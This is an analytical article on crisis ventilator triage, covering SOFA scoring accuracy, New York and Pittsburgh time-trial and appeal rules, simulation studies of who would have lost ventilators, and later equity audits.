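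Walsh and colleagues then tried a small change, dividing the blue group into three by latest SOFA score and taking ventilators from the sickest first. Under the revised rule, more patients lost a ventilator, about 188 instead of 164, partly because the original rule had sometimes left ventilators with patients who soon died, which freed the machines anyway. But only 25.3 per cent of the patients who lost a ventilator would have survived with it, so the number of would-be survivors who lost one fell from about 73 to about 47. The researchers tested the change on the same patients whose data had revealed the problem, so it might help less in another outbreak.

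A French study was more favourable to triage. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* applied a national protocol to 225 patients at admission and again around day 10. Withholding or withdrawing intensive care from the lowest-priority group would have caused 32 avoidable deaths. It would also have freed 1,225 days of care, enough to treat 92 patients with better prospects, 60 of whom would have survived, for a net gain of 28 lives. This estimate assumes that suitable patients are always waiting and would very probably die without intensive care. Triage can save lives even when some of the patients who lose treatment would have survived, because one long stay may use up the time that several others need.

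### Different rules and different raters

In *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) checked whether two triage rules agreed on which patients had the weakest claim to a ventilator. They compared New York's rule with one by the doctors Douglas White and Bernard Lo, on which the Pittsburgh policy was based, using 40,439 intensive care admissions of patients on ventilators at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. In its original form, the White and Lo rule combined SOFA with points for specific chronic illnesses.

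| | New York | White and Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions in the lowest-priority group | 3,612 (8.9%) | 1,738 (4.3%) |
| Survival to discharge, highest-priority group | 83% | 79% |
| Survival to discharge, middle group | 67% | 67% |
| Survival to discharge, lowest-priority group | 39% | 56% |

Only 655 admissions were in the lowest group under both rules. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.20. Of the admissions that New York's rule put in the lowest group, the other rule put 1,434 in the highest.

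This does not prove either rule wrong. New York's planners wanted to save people from the present illness, while White and Lo also gave weight to how long patients would live afterwards. Both rules put the groups in the right order, and New York's separated them better. But more than half of the patients whom White and Lo's rule ranked lowest were discharged alive, which would be hard to explain to someone refused a ventilator because of a poor prognosis.

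A patient's SOFA score also depended on when it was measured. Wunsch and colleagues calculated each score twice, from the first results after admission and from the worst results in the first 24 hours. The two scores differed in 60 per cent of cases, and by at least two points in 19 per cent. A hospital that does not specify which results to use may give the same patient two different priorities on the same day.

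*Winning the Lottery* (Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues, 2025) applied six American protocols to the same nine invented patients and three free ventilators. No two protocols produced the same allocation. A 45-year-old nurse with a SOFA score of 14 received a ventilator only under California's rule, because of her job. Nine patients are too few to show how often such differences would arise. The study also appears to misread New York's 2015 guidelines, since it says ties are settled by order of arrival, while the guidelines recommend drawing lots. If researchers can make this mistake without time pressure, a triage officer could make it during a surge.

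Different people can also reach different results with the same rule. Emeruwa (2023), in *Critical Care in a Healthcare Crisis*, tested the University of California's policy at two Los Angeles hospitals in the early summer of 2021, while patients continued to receive their usual care. A member of the future triage team, usually a nurse, scored each patient, and a doctor from the research team independently scored some of the same patients, producing 139 pairs of ratings. The policy had six categories, including one for patients temporarily exempt from triage, for instance after a transplant.

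The intraclass correlation was 0.37, on a scale where 1 means raters always agree and values close to 0 mean their ratings have nothing in common. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.4 poor. Kappa was 0.32. The future triage team put 30 per cent of patients in the lowest of the three ordinary priority groups, while the doctors put 12 per cent there. The triage team also exempted 14 patients, compared with the doctors' four.

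Raters agreed better on most of the chronic illnesses that the policy listed, such as advanced cirrhosis, so Emeruwa doubted that these illnesses caused most of the disagreement. The study could not show which raters were right, because there was no official correct answer for each patient. But a written rule and a purpose-built computer form did not guarantee consistency, even among people the hospital had chosen for the job. The Washington triage teams, who judged survival without any score, reached a kappa of 0.53. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the categories differed and the Washington kappa was weighted, but they give little reason to assume a detailed score is always more consistent than a group's judgement.

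### How well SOFA predicts death

Most of these rules depend on SOFA, which researchers had tested mainly on general intensive care patients and on people with sepsis. Many COVID-19 patients had severe lung failure while their other organs still worked, so their scores were low even when they were in great danger.

*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* reports on 3,707 patients, about a third of whom had COVID-19. Of these patients, 86 per cent had SOFA scores of 1 to 7. Nearly all of them would have been in New York's red group, and the officer would have had to choose among them by lot. Survival was 76 per cent in that band, 56 per cent for scores of 8 to 11 and 48 per cent for higher scores. Survival varied more with age, falling from 93 per cent among patients under 25 to 50 per cent among those over 85. New York's planners had considered using old age as a criterion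 but rejected it as discriminatory. They gave up some accuracy for fairness, as Pittsburgh's planners did when they subtracted points for jobs and neighbourhoods.

A score can also be miscalibrated for one group. If it predicts that 60 per cent of a group will die and only 50 per cent do, it overestimates that group's risk, even if it ranks the people within it correctly. The University of Pittsburgh cites research showing that SOFA was poor at distinguishing COVID-19 patients who would die from those who would live, and that it overestimated deaths among Black patients compared with White patients. In its 2021 policy, the university therefore named LAPS2, a score based on laboratory results and vital signs, as its example of a better predictor, citing evidence that it was more accurate and better calibrated for racial minorities.

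When a rule divides patients into bands, even a modest error in estimated risk can change a patient's priority. Suppose a Black patient has a 45 per cent risk of dying but the score puts it at 55 per cent. Under Pittsburgh's table, the patient gets 3 points instead of 2 and falls behind a White patient with the same true risk. The neighbourhood adjustment would correct this for a patient who lives in a very disadvantaged area, but not for a Black patient from a wealthier district.

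Hospitals have good reason to distrust SOFA's predictions for Black patients, but the effect on who gets a ventilator is less clear and seems to vary with the rule and the hospital. In the New York City simulation, the rule did not appear to worsen racial disparities, although the hospitals had not recorded the race of about a third of the patients. Wunsch and colleagues found slightly more non-White patients in the lowest-priority group under both rules, but New York's did not place Black patients there disproportionately. Emeruwa simulated shortages in Los Angeles and found that neither SOFA nor the listed illnesses explained the racial differences in deaths.

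To detect miscalibration, someone has to compare predictions with outcomes for many patients, group by group. Checking a single case isn't enough, just as it wasn't enough to show that the X-ray program had learned the wrong features.

### Lotteries and first come, first served

If scores are this unreliable, a hospital could allocate ventilators by lottery instead. Every patient who needs one would have the same chance, and nobody's prejudice or faulty prediction could affect the result. Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist on New York's Task Force, preferred a lottery for this reason. The rest of the Task Force objected that it would give some ventilators to people who would die anyway while others who could have recovered went without. They also saw practical problems, such as how often to hold the draw and whether the public would trust it.

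First come, first served is even simpler, and hospitals already allocate intensive care beds this way in normal times. Staff never have to reallocate a ventilator. But arriving early depends partly on having a car, knowing about the disease and trusting hospitals, so the method favours people who already have advantages.

In the New York City simulation, random selection and first come, first served both look better than the Task Force expected. About 41 per cent of all 674 patients survived, compared with 44 per cent of those whom the rule selected to go without a ventilator. On these figures, choosing at random from the whole group would have done no worse. First come, first served, which leaves ventilators with the patients who already have them, would have saved more of those patients than reallocation saved among the new arrivals. These are rough comparisons, because each decision affects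 how many ventilators are free on later days.

Evidence from ordinary intensive care, however, favours a score over a lottery. Among the patients Wunsch and colleagues studied, survival was 83 per cent in New York's highest-priority group and 39 per cent in its lowest. A lottery that ignored such a large difference would cause many avoidable deaths. Whether a score is better than a lottery therefore depends on how well it predicts death from the disease causing the shortage, which nobody knows at the start of a new pandemic.

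Walsh and colleagues built their 2026 simulation to compare the methods. It uses data from 2,365 patients on ventilators at a New York City hospital system in the spring of 2020. It runs eight strategies 10,000 times each: a lottery, first come, first served, New York's rule, a revised version of that rule, and rules from Pittsburgh, Maryland, the University of California and the Canadian province of Saskatchewan. Each simulated day, patients join or leave the queue as they did in reality, and most of the strategies reassess people already on ventilators. The paper describes how the simulation works, and the survival results are reserved for separate publication.

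The simulation builds on the team's 2023 work and uses patients from the same city and the same period of the pandemic, so its results will not show whether a rule would suit a different disease. It also tests a version of the Pittsburgh rule that still uses SOFA, because the researchers could not program the newer estimates of hospital mortality. They also could not program several exclusions, including New York's general clause for other deadly conditions.

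Most planners combine a score with a lottery, which is sensible if the lottery is confined to patients whose prospects are about the same. New York's rule went wrong in the simulation because the blue group was so broad that it put patients with a good chance of recovery into the same draw as patients who were almost certain to die. If the groups are very narrow, a one-point difference that might disappear with the next blood test can decide who lives. Pittsburgh lets each hospital choose between the full scale and three broad groups, and acknowledges that nobody has tested the score extensively. A hospital can choose the width of the groups well only if it records its patients' outcomes and is willing to change the rule during the emergency.

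## Temporary treatment and scheduled reassessment

A scoring rule requires facts about the patient, but a patient who cannot breathe may die before anyone collects those facts. Planners therefore let treatment start before the triage decision and made that decision temporary.

### The first 90 minutes

Under the University of Pittsburgh policy, staff stabilise a patient as usual and may start temporary ventilation while the triage officer works towards the 90-minute target. Gathering information would probably take most of that time. The Washington triage teams discussed each patient for a median of 102 seconds once someone had filled in the form, but Pittsburgh's preferred severity score uses laboratory results, which take longer. The 90 minutes is a target in a written plan, so we cannot infer from it how quickly a crowded hospital would complete the task.

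New York's planners also expected treatment to start before anyone knew much about the patient. Ambulance crews sometimes insert a breathing tube on the way to hospital. Clinical advisers to the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law worried that crews would lack the information to apply the triage rules, so they agreed that emergency department staff would reassess these patients on arrival. If a patient came in alone and unable to speak, staff might not discover a condition that ruled out ventilation. The patient would then go on to the next triage step, and later assessments would probably reveal the condition.

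Temporary ventilation is possible only if a machine is free. Otherwise the patient has to wait on another form of support, and 90 minutes is far too long a wait for someone who depends completely on a ventilator. Han and Koch list oxygen masks, nasal tubes and masks that deliver air under pressure as alternatives. These may keep a patient alive until a ventilator becomes available, but they cannot support someone with severe influenza for long. New York's guidelines advise hospitals against using hand-squeezed bags to push air into the lungs, because the bags may not deliver enough oxygen and may spread the virus. If staff are short, the patient's family could also end up having to squeeze them.

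A hospital could reserve one ventilator for assessments and use it for up to 16 patients a day, at 90 minutes each. But that ventilator could otherwise treat about three patients a month if each needed it for ten days, which was typical of COVID-19. Anyone who fails the assessment also has to come off the machine, so the hospital withdraws treatment that it would otherwise have refused to start.

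### New York's checks at 48 and 120 hours

Under New York's guidelines, a patient receives a ventilator for a time trial. The treating doctor recalculates the patient's SOFA score after 48 hours, after 120 hours and every 48 hours after that. The triage officer assigns the patient to a colour group based on the new score and how it has changed since the last check.

In 2006, the clinical advisers based the first two intervals on how long they expected ventilation to take to help patients with severe influenza. They knew the right length would depend on the virus. A 24-hour trial would let more patients get a ventilator than a longer trial would, but staff would have to take more people off ventilators.

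| Check | Red: highest priority | Yellow: intermediate priority | Blue: lowest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 7 or less and falling; up to 11 and falling for a patient who started in yellow | 7 or less, unchanged | Over 11; 8 to 11 with no improvement |
| 120 hours | 7 or less, down by at least 3 points since the last check | 7 or less, down by 1 or 2 points | Over 11; 7 or less with no improvement |

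A patient whose score has risen can also lose the ventilator. Patients in the blue group lose theirs first, followed by those in the yellow group if no blue patients remain. A patient in either group keeps the ventilator if nobody eligible is waiting for it. Between checks, the triage officer can reallocate a ventilator only if the patient using it develops a condition on the exclusion list and someone else needs it.

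The second check is strict. A patient with only lung failure might score 4, and would have to reach 1 within three days to stay in the red group. The chart also leaves out scores of 8 to 11 at 120 hours. A patient who starts at 10 and falls to 9 at the first check and 8 at the second has improved both times, but fits no group on the chart. Researchers who later simulated the rule put such patients in the blue group, where they could lose the ventilator.

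### What would have happened to 884 patients

Walsh and colleagues noted in 2026 that most simulations of triage rules cover only the first decision. These simulations leave out the rationing that happens after time trials, which made up most of the rationing in the team's 2023 simulation.

An earlier study, *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed* (Walsh, Pradhan and colleagues, 2022), tested the trials more directly by applying New York's criteria to 884 COVID-19 patients at one hospital system in the city. All of them had been on ventilators between March and July 2020, and 41 per cent had survived. The simulation did not account for how many ventilators the hospitals owned. Any patient who fell into the blue group was refused a ventilator or taken off one, and was assumed to die.

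| Day of check | Patients assessed | Refused or lost a ventilator | Of these, survived in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of intubation | 884 | 121 (14%) | 31 (26%) |
| Day 2 | 678 | 404 (60%) | 136 (34%) |
| Day 5 | 226 | 162 (72%) | 75 (46%) |
| Day 7 | 56 | 49 (88%) | 34 (69%) |
| Days 9 and 11 | 7 at most | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 884 | 742 (83.9%) | 280 (37.7%) |

The paper describes all 742 patients as having their ventilators reallocated, but 121 would never have received one. The other 621 would have started treatment and then had it withdrawn, nearly two-thirds of them on the second day. Of about 360 patients who actually survived, only 65 would have come off the ventilator and survived under the rule.

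Patients who would have lost their ventilators later were more likely to have survived in reality. Of the 49 patients who would have lost a ventilator on day 7, 42 had fairly low scores that were not improving, and 79 per cent of those 42 went home alive.

The 83.9 per cent is an upper limit, because the simulation assumes that someone is always waiting for a ventilator. For the same reason, the study cannot show how many people the reallocated ventilators would have saved. Walsh and colleagues could only compare the survival rate of patients who lost a ventilator on or after day 5, which was 46 to 75 per cent depending on the day, with the 43 per cent they expected among new patients. This suggests that late reallocation would have led to more deaths. Their 2023 simulation, which did limit the supply of ventilators, also suggested this.

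Missing test results also affect a time trial, because it compares two scores. The researchers again counted a missing part of the score as normal. A patient whose test was missing only at the first check could therefore appear to have got worse and lose the ventilator, while a patient whose test was missing only at the second could appear to have improved. One hundred of the 884 patients had no score on the day of intubation, so the researchers used the next day's. Many COVID-19 patients were also heavily sedated, which made the brain component of the score hard to assess.

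There is almost no evidence from real use of time trials. Walsh and colleagues knew of only one documented case of ventilator rationing in New York City during the first surge, and it involved the plan's exclusion criteria rather than a time trial.

### Influenza trials and COVID-19 patients

Half of the 884 COVID-19 patients needed a ventilator for more than ten days, and a quarter for more than 23, but the rule's second check, on day 5, requires clear improvement. In Wunsch and colleagues' earlier study of general intensive care patients, the median time on a ventilator was about two days. When they applied New York's criteria, only 5 per cent of the patients they assessed fell into the lowest group at the first reassessment and 28 per cent at the second, compared with 60 and 72 per cent of the COVID-19 patients. The COVID-19 patients were sicker to begin with, which may explain part of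 the gap.

Han and Koch advised against strictly following the 48- and 120-hour checks for COVID-19. New York's guidelines allowed the state to change the intervals, but Fins recalled that the health department's talks about doing so ended without new guidance. The problem was not confined to New York, since about two-thirds of the crisis guidelines in one review used the same timetable.

In their 2022 simulation, Walsh and colleagues tested moving the first check from day 2 to day 5 and the second from day 5 to day 7. The number of survivors rose by 49 per cent, from 65 to 97, but this was still barely more than a quarter of the number who survived in reality. Extending the trial helps little if a patient who is stable but recovering slowly still counts as a failure. The simulation also could not measure how longer trials would harm patients waiting for a ventilator, because nobody in it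 died waiting.

Pittsburgh's 2021 policy changes the length of the trial and the reassessment at the end. Hospital leaders set the length as early in the emergency as possible, based on what doctors know about the disease, and revise it as doctors learn more. Patients with other illnesses may get a trial of a different length, and some disabled patients may need a longer one to show a benefit. At reassessment, the triage team considers new complications as well as severity scores. The team can also act before the trial ends if a patient has a catastrophe such as a massive stroke.

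Under New York's rule, patients must improve to be sure of keeping a ventilator, whereas Pittsburgh's rule removes it only if they clearly deteriorate. For a disease with slow recovery, Pittsburgh's test seems much safer for patients already on ventilators, but it would free fewer ventilators for new patients. Its flexible trial length is also least useful at the start of a new pandemic, when nobody knows how long patients take to recover. Walsh and colleagues' 2026 simulation used a version of the Pittsburgh rule that reassessed patients every three days, so it does not show how well a trial length fitted to COVID-19 would have worked.

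### Withdrawing a ventilator and never giving one

Time trials assume that a hospital may take a ventilator from someone who could still benefit from it. Some people think this is worse than refusing the ventilator at the start. *On the ethics of withholding and withdrawing medical treatment* sets out one argument for this view. Switching off the machine looks more like killing because the doctor's act causes the death, whereas a doctor who never starts ventilation has refrained from intervening, and the illness causes the death.

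Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020), in *Is withdrawing treatment really more problematic than withholding treatment?*, reject the distinction between withdrawing and withholding treatment. They imagine John, who has been on a ventilator for two weeks and has less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. Arthur then arrives with a better than even chance and needs about a week of treatment, but no ventilator is free. If the doctors leave John on the ventilator, they have decided not to treat Arthur. Cameron and colleagues argue that arriving first does not give John a stronger claim, and that a hospital should apply the same criteria to both men.

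Their argument answers the point about causes well, because in a shortage leaving a ventilator with its current patient also leads to a death. It also counts against New York's rule, because that rule is harder on people already in treatment than on new arrivals. A new arrival with a score of 6 has the highest priority, while a patient whose score has stayed at 6 for five days falls into the lowest group. In the simulation of 884 patients, 40 per cent of those who lost a ventilator had survived in reality, compared with 26 per cent of those refused one at the start.

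The fairness objection is harder to dismiss. In the public discussions reported in *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, participants generally accepted reallocating a ventilator if the patient using it was not improving much and it might save someone else. Some rejected reallocation altogether, partly because the first patient had already met the criteria for getting a ventilator. Staff can partly answer this objection by explaining the conditions at the start. A South African paper, *Prioritising ‘already-scarce’ intensive care unit resources in the midst of COVID-19*, advises them to present ventilation to families as a time-limited trial. It also warns against trials so short that patients lose their ventilators a few days before they would have benefited.

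A ventilator that a disabled person already uses at home is different because the hospital never offered it as a trial. Reynolds, Guidry-Grimes and Savin argue in *Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation* (2020) that taking such a ventilator is an assault on the person's bodily and social integrity. Pittsburgh forbids hospitals to reallocate these ventilators. New York protects people who stay at home or in long-term care, but applies the triage rules to them if they enter an acute hospital. Han and Koch admit that this could frighten some of them away from treatment they need.

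The dispute also affects patients who have not yet been treated. In April 2020 the Medical Defence Union, which advises British doctors on legal risks, told them to get a court ruling before withdrawing life-saving treatment that was still in a patient's interests. The British Medical Association had advised that withdrawing and withholding treatment were ethically the same. Cameron and colleagues warned that doctors who expected to need a court's permission would hesitate to ventilate anyone likely to need it for long. In their hypothetical example, a hospital refuses a bed to Donald, whose chances are the same as John's, while some are still free, because its doctors fear they won't be able to take it back.

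In their view, more people would get a chance of treatment if a hospital used all its ventilators and withdrew some than if it kept a fifth idle and withdrew none. But a hospital using every machine has none left for the next patient's 90-minute assessment. Withdrawal also takes time, because the team has to choose a patient, tell the family and perhaps hear an appeal. Even a hospital willing to withdraw treatment may therefore need to keep a machine or two free.

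A first decision is provisional only if staff are prepared to reverse it, just as an engineer who blocks a server's connections must be ready to restore them. Under the Medical Defence Union's advice, putting a patient on a ventilator would in practice commit the hospital for as long as the patient needed it. New York's rule lets staff reverse the decision for anyone who does not keep improving. Pittsburgh's lets them do so mainly for patients who are clearly dying, so a stable patient could keep the ventilator for weeks while others wait.

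## Appeals against individual triage decisions

While a hospital considers an appeal against a triage decision, at least one patient has to wait for a ventilator. Suppose two people need the last free ventilator, the triage officer gives it to one of them, and the other's family appeals. If the hospital keeps the machine idle during the appeal, the chosen patient may get worse or die. If it starts treating that patient at once, the other patient has to wait, and if the appeal succeeds, the hospital must take the ventilator away from someone who has just received it. When the appeal is against a withdrawal, the patient already on the ventilator keeps it during the appeal, and the next patient has to wait.

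### Pittsburgh's two kinds of appeal

The University of Pittsburgh policy lets patients, families and clinicians appeal triage decisions, but it restricts appeals of a first allocation much more than appeals of a withdrawal. Its planners expected first allocations to happen so fast that only an immediate appeal would be practical. A first allocation can be appealed only for an error in the score or a tiebreaker, which the triage team checks by recalculating. The treating doctor or the triage officer should be ready to explain the calculation if the family asks.

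The policy allows a fuller appeal against a withdrawal because withdrawals trouble people more and depend more on clinical judgement. The person appealing explains the objection to the triage officer, and the triage team explains its decision. The case then goes immediately to the triage review committee, whose members may include the chief medical officer, the chief nursing officer, a lawyer, ethicists and an off-duty triage officer. Any three of them can give a final decision by telephone.

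A family could argue to this committee that the triage team had exaggerated a patient's decline, but not that hospitals should never withdraw ventilators. The second objection would apply to every patient, so it belongs in a later review of the rules or in court. The policy does not say who decides whether an objection is really about the rules. The family has to explain its objection to the triage officer first, so the officer could end up deciding whether the committee hears a complaint about the officer's own decision. A hospital could prevent this by sending every withdrawal appeal to the committee.

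The policy requires that the appeal not harm patients waiting for the ventilator, but it sets no deadline in minutes. If the next patient is already getting worse, no hearing could meet that requirement.

### Why other planners limited appeals

Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues (2017), in *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources*, ruled out appeals against first allocations. They thought hearings would be unworkable with many people waiting for triage, and they expected other members of the triage team to catch any miscalculation. They also argued that the scoring rule left no "vaguely worded grants of discretion to argue about". This last claim is hard to accept. The rule adds three points for an illness likely to cause death within a year, but its list of such illnesses is explicitly incomplete, so someone has to judge whether an unlisted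 illness qualifies.

Maryland allows appeals against withdrawals, partly because many people at its public forums had moral doubts about reallocation. The state's attorney general had also advised that a lawful process must include notice to the patient or family and, if feasible, a rapid appeal to someone outside the triage team. Maryland's deadline, which is more realistic than Pittsburgh's, requires the committee to act before a wrong decision harms the patient on the ventilator, without unduly delaying a correct decision that would help someone else.

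The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law accepted that real-time appeals protect patients best. They can stop a wrongful refusal before it does harm and expose a careless or abusive triage officer sooner than a later review would. But it feared that a severe shortage would produce more appeals than staff could handle. It also expected doctors to challenge withdrawals out of duty to their own patients, however poor those patients' chances. Members of its focus groups had concluded that real-time review would be impossible in a pandemic.

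It added that an appeal would be unlikely to change a decision that followed the guidelines, since they use only clinical measures. This is true, but a narrow appeal is mainly meant to find decisions that did not follow the guidelines.

The Task Force expected courts to look more favourably on its hybrid of narrow real-time appeals and later review of every case, because the combination could prevent individual errors and improve later decisions. Hospitals could also adapt it. They would have time for real-time appeals if doctors learned that patients with the new disease could usually wait a while for a ventilator. A hospital with no staff to spare could rely on retrospective review alone, but its patients would then have no appeal when exhausted staff were probably making the most mistakes.

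### Automatic review and one-day appeals

The University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group (2020), in its policy *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care*, has a triage review committee check every reallocation before it happens, even if nobody objects to the withdrawal. The committee also checks every triage decision about a patient who cannot make decisions and has nobody to speak for them. It recalculates the score from all the relevant information, ideally within 30 minutes.

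The workload seems manageable for a large hospital system. At the reallocation rate in Walsh and colleagues' 2023 simulation, automatic review would have added about ten cases a day, or five hours of committee time if each took the full 30 minutes. A small hospital would have fewer cases but also fewer reviewers.

*Operationalization of critical care triage during a pandemic surge* (Anantham, Chai-Lim and colleagues, 2020), a review from Singapore, proposed a slower appeal. A committee that might include members of the public would check whether staff had applied the criteria correctly and give a binding answer quickly, for example within a day. A patient who needed intensive care immediately would receive it in the meantime, on the explicit understanding that staff might later withdraw it.

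Ventilating patients while their appeals are heard protects them well, but it requires a free ventilator. If a typical patient needs ventilation for ten days, ten one-day appeals use as much ventilator time as one patient's whole treatment. The same time would cover 480 half-hour reviews. Families would also have a strong reason to appeal every refusal, since even a hopeless appeal would bring a day of treatment.

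| Plan | What people can dispute | Who decides | Time allowed | Treatment in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, first allocation | An error in the score or tiebreaker | The triage team | Immediate, with no limit in minutes | Not specified |
| Pittsburgh, withdrawal | Anything except the framework itself | Independent committee, at least three members | Fast enough not to harm patients who are waiting | The patient keeps the ventilator |
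| Maryland, withdrawal | Anything except the framework or a request for an exception to it | Independent committee, at least three members present | No undue delay to correct decisions | The patient keeps the ventilator |
| New York | Procedural or technical faults | Not specified | Before the hospital carries out the decision | A patient facing withdrawal keeps the ventilator |
| University of California | Whether staff followed the policy; review of reallocations is automatic | Triage review committee | Ideally 30 minutes | A patient facing reallocation keeps the ventilator |
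| Singapore proposal | Whether staff applied the criteria correctly | Review committee, possibly with public members | For example, a day | Temporary intensive care if needed |

### One appeal in Pittsburgh and California

Suppose Daniel, 58, has been on a ventilator for eight days and is stable. Someone has filed another patient's blood result in his record, which makes his kidneys appear to be failing. At 6 p.m. the triage team decides that he is much worse and that his ventilator should go to Elena, who is struggling to breathe through a mask in the emergency department. The times below are invented, apart from California's 30-minute target.

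| Time | Pittsburgh | University of California |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | The triage officer tells Daniel's doctor about the decision | The team refers the reallocation to the review committee |
| 6:10 | The doctor starts trying to telephone Daniel's daughter | A committee member starts scoring Daniel from his full record |
| 6:20 | The daughter answers, and the doctor explains the decision | The member sees another patient's name on the blood result |
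| 6:25 | The doctor is still explaining | The committee stops the reallocation and tells Daniel's doctor |
| 6:35 | The daughter says a nurse told her that morning that his kidneys were fine, and she appeals | The triage team is looking for another ventilator for Elena |
| 6:45 | The triage officer hears her reasons and contacts the committee | |
| 7:00 | Three members join a call, and the doctor finds the misfiled result | |
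| 7:10 | The committee votes to leave Daniel on the ventilator | |

Daniel keeps his ventilator under both procedures, but Pittsburgh's takes 45 minutes longer. If the blood result had really been Daniel's, Elena would have spent that time waiting for a ventilator that was rightly hers. Pittsburgh's procedure also worked only because the daughter answered the phone and remembered what the nurse had said. The policy requires staff to tell the patient or family before withdrawing a ventilator, but does not specify how long they should keep trying to reach someone.

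California's procedure could also have failed, because a hurried committee member who used the triage team's summary instead of the full record would have repeated the mistake. The Pittsburgh policy allows clinicians to appeal, and Daniel's doctor knew about the decision at 6:00, so an appeal from the doctor could have been the fastest check.

### What a family can find out in time

During the pandemic, relatives often could not visit the hospital. Anantham and colleagues describe families in quarantine who depended on telephone and video calls for news. In one call, a relative might have to take in that the patient was likely to die, learn that an appeal was possible and think of grounds for it.

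The University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group tells hospitals to give the patient or family a written explanation in plain language. It covers how the team reached its decision, the medical facts behind it, what may happen without intensive care, and how appeals work. Staff also explain all this in person, with an interpreter if necessary. Explaining it properly could easily take longer than the 30 minutes the committee has for its review.

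Families can easily spot some errors. If the triage officer had recorded Ben, the supermarket cashier in the earlier Pittsburgh example, as unemployed, his total would have been 3 instead of 2, and he would have lost the ventilator to Anna. His sister could correct that in a minute, but only if someone had told her that jobs counted. The University of Pittsburgh policy suggests telling families which medical factors mattered and that others, such as race and insurance, did not. It does not instruct staff to explain the points unless the family asks.

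New York's rule for adults uses only clinical measurements, so relatives there would find less to correct. A doctor is much more likely than a relative to notice a missing platelet count.

California's policy has clinicians file all appeals. The treating doctor, or another licensed staff member who has consulted that doctor, decides whether to appeal after considering the family's concerns. This should screen out appeals that have no chance of success, and it spares families from arguing about laboratory results. But patients whose doctor is too busy to appeal, or agrees with the triage team, may have no way to contest a first refusal. Automatic review covers such patients only if they cannot make decisions and have no one to represent them.

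### Calculating the score again

When Pittsburgh's triage team recalculates a first score, it should find a mistake in the addition, or the point missing from Ben's score once his sister has spoken up. It is less likely to notice that it has misunderstood the rule, and it may repeat a doubtful judgement. Carla, the patient with cancer, received four points because the team expected her to die within a year. If her own doctor disagreed, the same team would probably add the four points again. The policy does not specify whether a mistaken prognosis counts as an error in the score.

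A better check would have someone who has not seen the first total calculate the second. The triage officer arriving for the next shift could do this during the half-hour handover, and an off-duty officer could do it by telephone at other times. The second person should also go back to the patient's record, because adding up the same wrong figures again would not reveal the mistake. Similarly, rerunning an AI system that warns of deterioration on the same faulty reading will not reveal the fault.

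A committee that scores patients independently might overturn many decisions even when neither it nor the triage team has made a clear mistake. This could happen if their scores differed as much as the two sets of ratings did in Emeruwa's Los Angeles test of the University of California's policy. Hospitals should decide beforehand what counts as an error and what is only a second opinion.

The most serious fault in New York's rule was that it took ventilators from patients who were recovering slowly, and even a perfect recalculation would not reveal this. In the simulation by Walsh and colleagues, these patients lost their ventilators when the rule was applied correctly, so an appeal over a technical error would have failed. An argument that COVID-19 patients recover slowly would have been an objection to the framework.

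### Appeals in real emergencies

There appears to be no published record of anyone appealing against a triage decision while crisis standards were in force. An appeal could have happened in Idaho, which put its northern hospitals under crisis standards on 6 September 2021 and extended them to the whole state ten days later, according to the American Hospital Association's *As Idaho Activates Crisis Standards of Care, Health Care Leaders Deliver*. One could also have happened in Alaska, but the accounts of its triage teams do not mention appeals.

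The lack of publicly known disputes over triage decisions is weak evidence that nobody objected, because hospitals have confidentiality and legal reasons to keep such disputes private. When triage was hidden from families, they also had no decision to appeal.

The closest case came before the pandemic, when Superstorm Sandy hit New York City in 2012 and Bellevue Hospital expected to lose power in two hours. A triage committee adapted the Ontario protocol and assessed the intensive care patients to choose six who would get electricity from a backup generator. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law describes the case briefly in its guidelines and does not say whether any patient, relative or doctor objected. A one-day appeal would have come too late, and even at California's pace, a single review committee hearing one case at a time could have decided only four before the power was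 due to fail.

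## Later audits and legal challenges to the rules

Appeals against individual decisions cannot correct a bad rule, and they may not reveal a bias too slight to notice in one patient's case. Planners expected later audits to reveal such biases. People who objected to the rules took their complaints to a federal civil rights office in the United States and to the Constitutional Court in Germany.

### Pittsburgh's equity review

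The University of Pittsburgh policy calls its audit a periodic equity review. Experts in health equity, bioethics, medicine, nursing and hospital operations carry it out, and they must come from outside the triage committee. They check whether triage officers applied the rule effectively, fairly and on time. They also look for unintended differences in who received treatment, including by race, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and disability.

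Some of the necessary records would already exist, because the triage team sends its decisions and supporting documents to hospital leaders every day. But to find the patterns described in the policy, reviewers would also need each patient's race, disability status and outcome, and the facts behind each score. Hospitals don't always have this information. New York City's records of race, for example, had gaps.

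Suppose reviewers select 100 patients whose records show similar chronic illnesses and a similar risk of dying in hospital. The triage officer had to judge whether each patient had an end-stage illness that would probably cause death within a year. A yes adds four points to the patient's score. The figures are invented.

| Patients | Number | Given the extra four points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
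| With a long-standing disability | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Without one | 60 | 9 | 15% |

Any of these 23 judgements might look reasonable on its own, because doctors can disagree in good faith about a prognosis. But if officers had given the points to 15 per cent of each group, only six disabled patients would have received them instead of 14. By a standard statistical test, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 50. The reviewers would have good reason to think that something had gone wrong in about eight cases. But they would not know which eight, so they could not tell any particular family that their relative had gone without a ventilator because of bias.

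With 20 patients, chance would produce the same gap about three times in ten, so a small hospital would have to combine its records with those of other hospitals. The comparison also assumes that the two groups were equally ill. An officer who wrongly believes that a disabled patient is dying may record the illness as worse than it is, and the table would then not show the bias.

A refusal can also make a wrong prediction look right. If a patient gets the extra points, is refused a ventilator and dies, the death seems to confirm the poor prognosis. Reviewers can test the prognosis only on patients who got the extra points but still received a ventilator because enough were free. Researchers who simulated triage avoided this problem because their patients had received normal treatment. Audits of AI alerts have the opposite problem, because a correct sepsis alert may look false if staff act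 on it and the patient never becomes seriously ill.

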